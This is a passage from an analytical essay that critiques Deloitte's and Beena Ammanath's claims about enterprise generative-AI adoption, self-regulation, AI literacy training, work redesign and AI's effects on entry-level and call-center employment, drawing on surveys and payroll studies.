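In 2023, Deloitte argued that not adopting generative AI was the greater risk because other organizations were exploring it and "standing still means falling behind." Ammanath made a similar argument on the podcast, saying that either you use AI now "or you lose your competitive advantage." Neither named a company that had lost business by waiting.

The list of benefits in the January 2026 report comes closest to evidence. Of the companies surveyed, 66% reported better efficiency and productivity, 40% reported lower costs and 20% reported higher revenue, while 74% hoped to increase revenue in future. These figures reflect adopters' opinions of their own projects. The low share reporting higher revenue also casts doubt on the idea that adopters are already taking customers from everyone else.

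In practice, most companies are choosing between adopting generative AI now and adopting it later. A company that waits a year can buy a better-tested product and learn from other companies' accidents, though its staff will have had less practice. It gains little by waiting if the tool drafts internal memos, but it may gain a lot if the tool can make payments. Ammanath's rule that risk depends on the use should apply to this choice too, and it does not support a general warning against waiting.

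Ammanath defends early adoption by comparing AI to the first cars. People drove them on roads built for horses, with no speed limits and many accidents, but still traveled faster. She argues that companies should likewise use AI now and change their controls as they learn. But early cars also endangered pedestrians, who didn't share the drivers' benefit, and governments rather than carmakers set the speed limits.

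### Company discretion and outside rules

Deloitte leaves each company to judge which uses of AI are responsible, and Ammanath defended that freedom in a 2023 column without opposing regulation. She wanted companies to balance existing rules with their own, and expected self-regulation to prepare them for later laws. She praised Microsoft, Walmart and Salesforce for setting up teams to handle self-regulation. She also argued that failing to self-regulate could harm a company more than fines would, through weak security, wasted investment or a damaged reputation.

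That incentive works only when the failure hurts the company, and a failure damages its reputation only if someone outside finds out. The retailer's tool also builds and stores a detailed profile of each shopper. Ammanath asks in the column whether customers know this, adds "Should they be aware?" and leaves the answer to the company. A retailer that profits from the profiles has a reason to answer no, and shoppers who do not know about them cannot respond by shopping elsewhere. An internal ethics board might object, but the retailer appoints its members, so there is a strong case for a rule from outside the company.

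Such a rule would not have to anticipate every tool, because a legislature could require companies to tell people when AI profiles them, name a responsible person and keep records of what agents do. Ammanath seems to accept something similar in medicine, where she expects companies seeking federal approval to explain each agent's contribution. The 2024 report she co-wrote also goes further than her column by warning about relying on companies as the main gatekeepers.

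Her complaint that regulation is slow has better support. In IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said all signs pointed to a pause in the EU's AI Act, because those affected "need to know what it is they have to adhere to." He found a delay acceptable but warned of its dangers. He also called the law a welcome attempt despite its faults. Ammanath's controls are worth having while companies wait for clear rules, and a company that already keeps an agent log and names an owner for each tool would find it easier to comply later.

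## Training, jobs and the redesign of work

An agent log is useful only if an employee can read it and notice when something is wrong. When Jon Herstein asked Ammanath on the AI-First Podcast what matters most in getting a company to change, she named AI literacy, for leaders and the board as well as staff. She based this on her years at long-established companies, where she would introduce a new technology and find that not everyone was with her.

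### What literacy should teach

Ammanath wants board members to know enough about AI to read a news story about it and judge whether it applies to their company, but she does not expect them to build an AI agent. Training should cover both AI's value and its risks, ideally together. People who learn only about the value tend to paste a chatbot's answer straight into a report, while those who learn only about the risks tend to avoid the tool or use it in secret. A marketing team could learn about both in half an hour by having a chatbot draft a product description and then checking it for invented features.

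In the Female Quotient's profile of her, Ammanath similarly advises individuals to use AI for low-stakes tasks they would normally do alone and compare the results. This works well for people who already know what a good result looks like, but it is much less useful to a new hire who has never done the task. Ammanath told ZDNET that training can look very different for workers with different skills and experience.

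Her evidence that literacy training works is weak. She recalled an earlier survey in which workforce optimism rose "by 72% or something significant" after such training, but did not name the survey. Greater optimism also doesn't show greater skill, and a worker who feels better about AI may check its output less.

Near the end of the podcast, she said that a good tool should need no training and that people "should not even know there's AI under the hood." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her advice. An intern who doesn't know that a product contains AI cannot ask the vendor the right questions about it, and Deloitte's framework requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. She was talking about ease of use, but an easy-to-use tool can still be labelled as AI.

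### How many companies train and hire

Ammanath told ZDNET that 45% of organizations were training staff in AI. According to Deloitte's announcement of the small poll behind that figure, roughly another 40% were nearly ready to do so. Fewer companies were hiring or planning to hire a chief ethics officer (38%) than an AI ethics researcher (53%), though the officer would have more power to stop a project.

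In a follow-up survey, Deloitte (2024) found that 76% of respondents' organizations trained their workforce in ethical AI and 63% trained their boards. The 76% is not comparable with the earlier 45%, because the first survey asked about preparing staff for AI in general and the second asked about ethics. The follow-up also found that 59% had either hired or planned to hire AI researchers for ethical decision-making.

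In the January 2026 report, Deloitte found that 53% of companies were educating their broader workforce to raise AI fluency, yet leaders still named insufficient skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. Just under 60% of workers had access to approved AI tools, and fewer than 60% of those used them daily, or about a third of the workforce. None of these figures measures what workers learned.

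### The factory warning system

When Ammanath worked at a manufacturing company, her team built a model that warned factory workers if a machine was going to overheat and fail within the next five hours. She remembers it as 99.99% accurate. But the workers had run those machines for years and trusted their own judgment more than an algorithm, so they ignored the warnings until they themselves thought a machine was about to fail. The company then gave workers points for using the tool, which they could exchange for a hat or other company merchandise, and Ammanath says this helped increase adoption.

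The story shows that people might not use an accurate tool, but not that the workers were wrong. Ammanath did not say how many breakdowns the tool prevented, before or after the points. Accuracy can also mislead when failures are rare. If a machine fails in one of every 10,000 five-hour periods, a system that never gives a warning is 99.99% accurate. An operator needs to know how many failures the tool catches and how many of its warnings are false. If most are false, ignoring them may be sensible, since each restart stops production.

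It is also unclear why the points worked. They may have persuaded workers to try the tool for long enough to see that it was right, in which case the company could have stopped the rewards after a few months. Or the workers may only have wanted the rewards. In an article on companies that make AI use a factor in promotions and pay, Deloitte similarly warns that workers may do the minimum needed to count as active users, then go back to working as before.

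Rewarding workers for using AI could also weaken what Ammanath calls human-led AI, in which AI does part of the task and people still make the decisions. An experienced operator may hear a grinding bearing when the tool shows nothing wrong, or know that one sensor gives a false reading every hot afternoon. If workers earn points by obeying warnings, an operator who acts on that knowledge earns fewer points.

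A better scheme would give operators the same points for checking the machine and recording a judgment, whether or not they agreed with the tool. The company could then compare the operators' judgments and the tool's with what happened to the machine, and learn where each does better. Workers would then have a better reason to trust the tool than a reward such as a hat.

### Culture and the pace of adoption

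Ammanath holds that culture sets a company's pace, and that faster adopters differ from slower ones largely in how much they invest in their workforce. Herstein asked whether that investment makes companies faster, or whether companies that want to move fast decide to invest. Ammanath replied that the leading companies treat AI as more than a technology project, which leaves his question open.

The January 2026 report also describes delays that have little to do with culture. A small team can run a pilot on clean data in a few months, but a finished system needs security reviews, compliance checks and connections to existing software, so a project planned for three months can take 18. Companies that blame their employees' attitudes for such delays may be overlooking problems with their data.

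### The day one method

Ammanath thinks companies get too little from AI when they fit it into old processes piece by piece. In her "day one" method, leaders ask how they would set up the business if they were starting today, knowing what AI can do and how agents are likely to develop. They begin with the product, work out which functions it needs, and decide what agents and people should each do.

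Expense management is one of the processes Ammanath mentions. Typically, an employee back from a business trip types the amounts from receipts into a form, a manager approves it, and a clerk checks it against company policy and pays. A piecemeal project might use AI to read the receipts, which would save some typing but leave the form, the approval and the clerk's check in place.

A company using the day one method would start from the purpose of expense claims: to pay for legitimate travel, catch fraud and keep tax records. It might then abolish the claim form. Employees would pay with a company card, and an AI agent would match each payment to the trip's bookings and approve ordinary payments below a set limit. A person would review the rest, such as an expensive client dinner or a hotel bill for a night when the employee was at home. Managers would stop approving taxi fares, and the clerk's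 job would change to investigating odd cases.

Redesigning work from a blank page can remove a step that serves a purpose nobody wrote down. For example, the manager who signs a form may be the only person who knows that a client meeting never took place. The company should therefore find out what each step does before removing it. The method also does not account for existing employees. A company may have ten clerks when the new design needs only three.

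Ammanath's claim that the method favors established companies over startups is therefore doubtful. She argues that older companies know their product and what works, and concedes that their culture will be the harder problem. But a startup can adopt the new expense process without retraining or dismissing anyone.

In the January 2026 report, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, although 34% said they were starting to transform their business deeply with it and another 30% were redesigning key processes. The report gives the example of a loan officer who has always relied on judgment and now receives an AI system's recommendation. The officer has to know when to override it and how to explain the decision to a customer. If the bank doesn't change the job description, each officer has to work this out alone.

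### Job fears and job forecasts

In early 2026 Ammanath told Herstein that she no longer heard people talk about AI taking jobs. She thought people had learned what AI cannot do, and said plenty of work remains, "it's just different kind of work." Months earlier she had been the guest on Tomorrowist's podcast episode *Navigating AI Disruption and the Fear of Worker Displacement*, whose summary described that fear as widespread. Her remark may be accurate about her own conversations, but many of those are with board members, whose jobs are not the first that companies plan to automate.

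The report she co-wrote gives workers good reason to worry. In it, 36% of companies expected to fully automate at least 10% of their jobs within a year, and 82% expected to within three years. At a company with 1,000 employees, that means 100 jobs or more. Leaders were forecasting automation, not layoffs, since a company can move people to other work. But 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs, so at least 66% expected this much automation within three years and had not redesigned jobs for it. Those companies would struggle to tell a clerk what other work there will be.

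Herstein suggested that AI can do jobs that companies never thought worth paying for, such as labeling millions of old documents, and Ammanath agreed. Using AI this way doesn't take anyone's job, but it also doesn't provide new jobs for clerks who have lost theirs.

### Entry-level careers

The executives Deloitte interviewed for the report worried about how people would learn their professions. Their companies were giving priority to automating entry-level jobs in data entry, reconciliation and first-level customer support, where long careers often begin. Deloitte concludes that companies will probably need other routes to advancement that still teach the basic processes.

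This is difficult in the expense department, for example, because a clerk learns to recognize a suspicious hotel bill by checking hundreds of ordinary ones, and under the new process the agent handles those. The company would have to pay trainees to review claims that don't need human review. It may prefer to hire an experienced investigator from elsewhere, but if every company does so, there will eventually be none to hire.

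Payroll data suggest that young workers are already finding it harder to get jobs in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of US workers at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks.

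The age pattern makes AI a plausible cause, and the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out. But some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, and it is smaller after adjustment for education and in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its recent graduates had taken before the new tools spread, then compared outcomes around late 2022. According to the US Census Bureau's summary, employment of new graduates from the most exposed majors initially fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

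Unemployment figures look less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. These results can be consistent, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is not counted as unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide a problem in some majors.

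There is also no evidence of mass job losses. In the ADP sample, total employment rose about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Deloitte's respondents made their one-year forecast in August and September 2025, so the forecast period has now ended. But the payroll figures cannot show how many jobs those companies automated, because a company can automate some jobs while adding others.

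### Call centers

Companies told Deloitte that first-level customer support was one of the first jobs they were automating, and it is already shrinking worldwide. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put call center headcount in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no year-over-year fall in any earlier quarter since 2009.

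In middle-income countries, call center employment moved in line with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office employment kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes specific to call centers, such as customers using websites and apps instead of phoning, could still explain the change. Revelio Labs says only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of AI chatbots.

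Global totals can hide differences between countries. In the Philippines, contact center and business process companies added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). He cautions that this does not prove AI is harmless, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

Few call center workers move into the different kind of work Ammanath describes. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

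Punongbayan asks of retraining, "upskill into what?" He wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships where automation removes the simple tasks recruits used to learn on, and he would judge publicly funded training by whether people get jobs, keep them and earn more. Companies could judge their AI literacy courses similarly, by counting how many clerks moved into the redesigned jobs and checking what they earn there.
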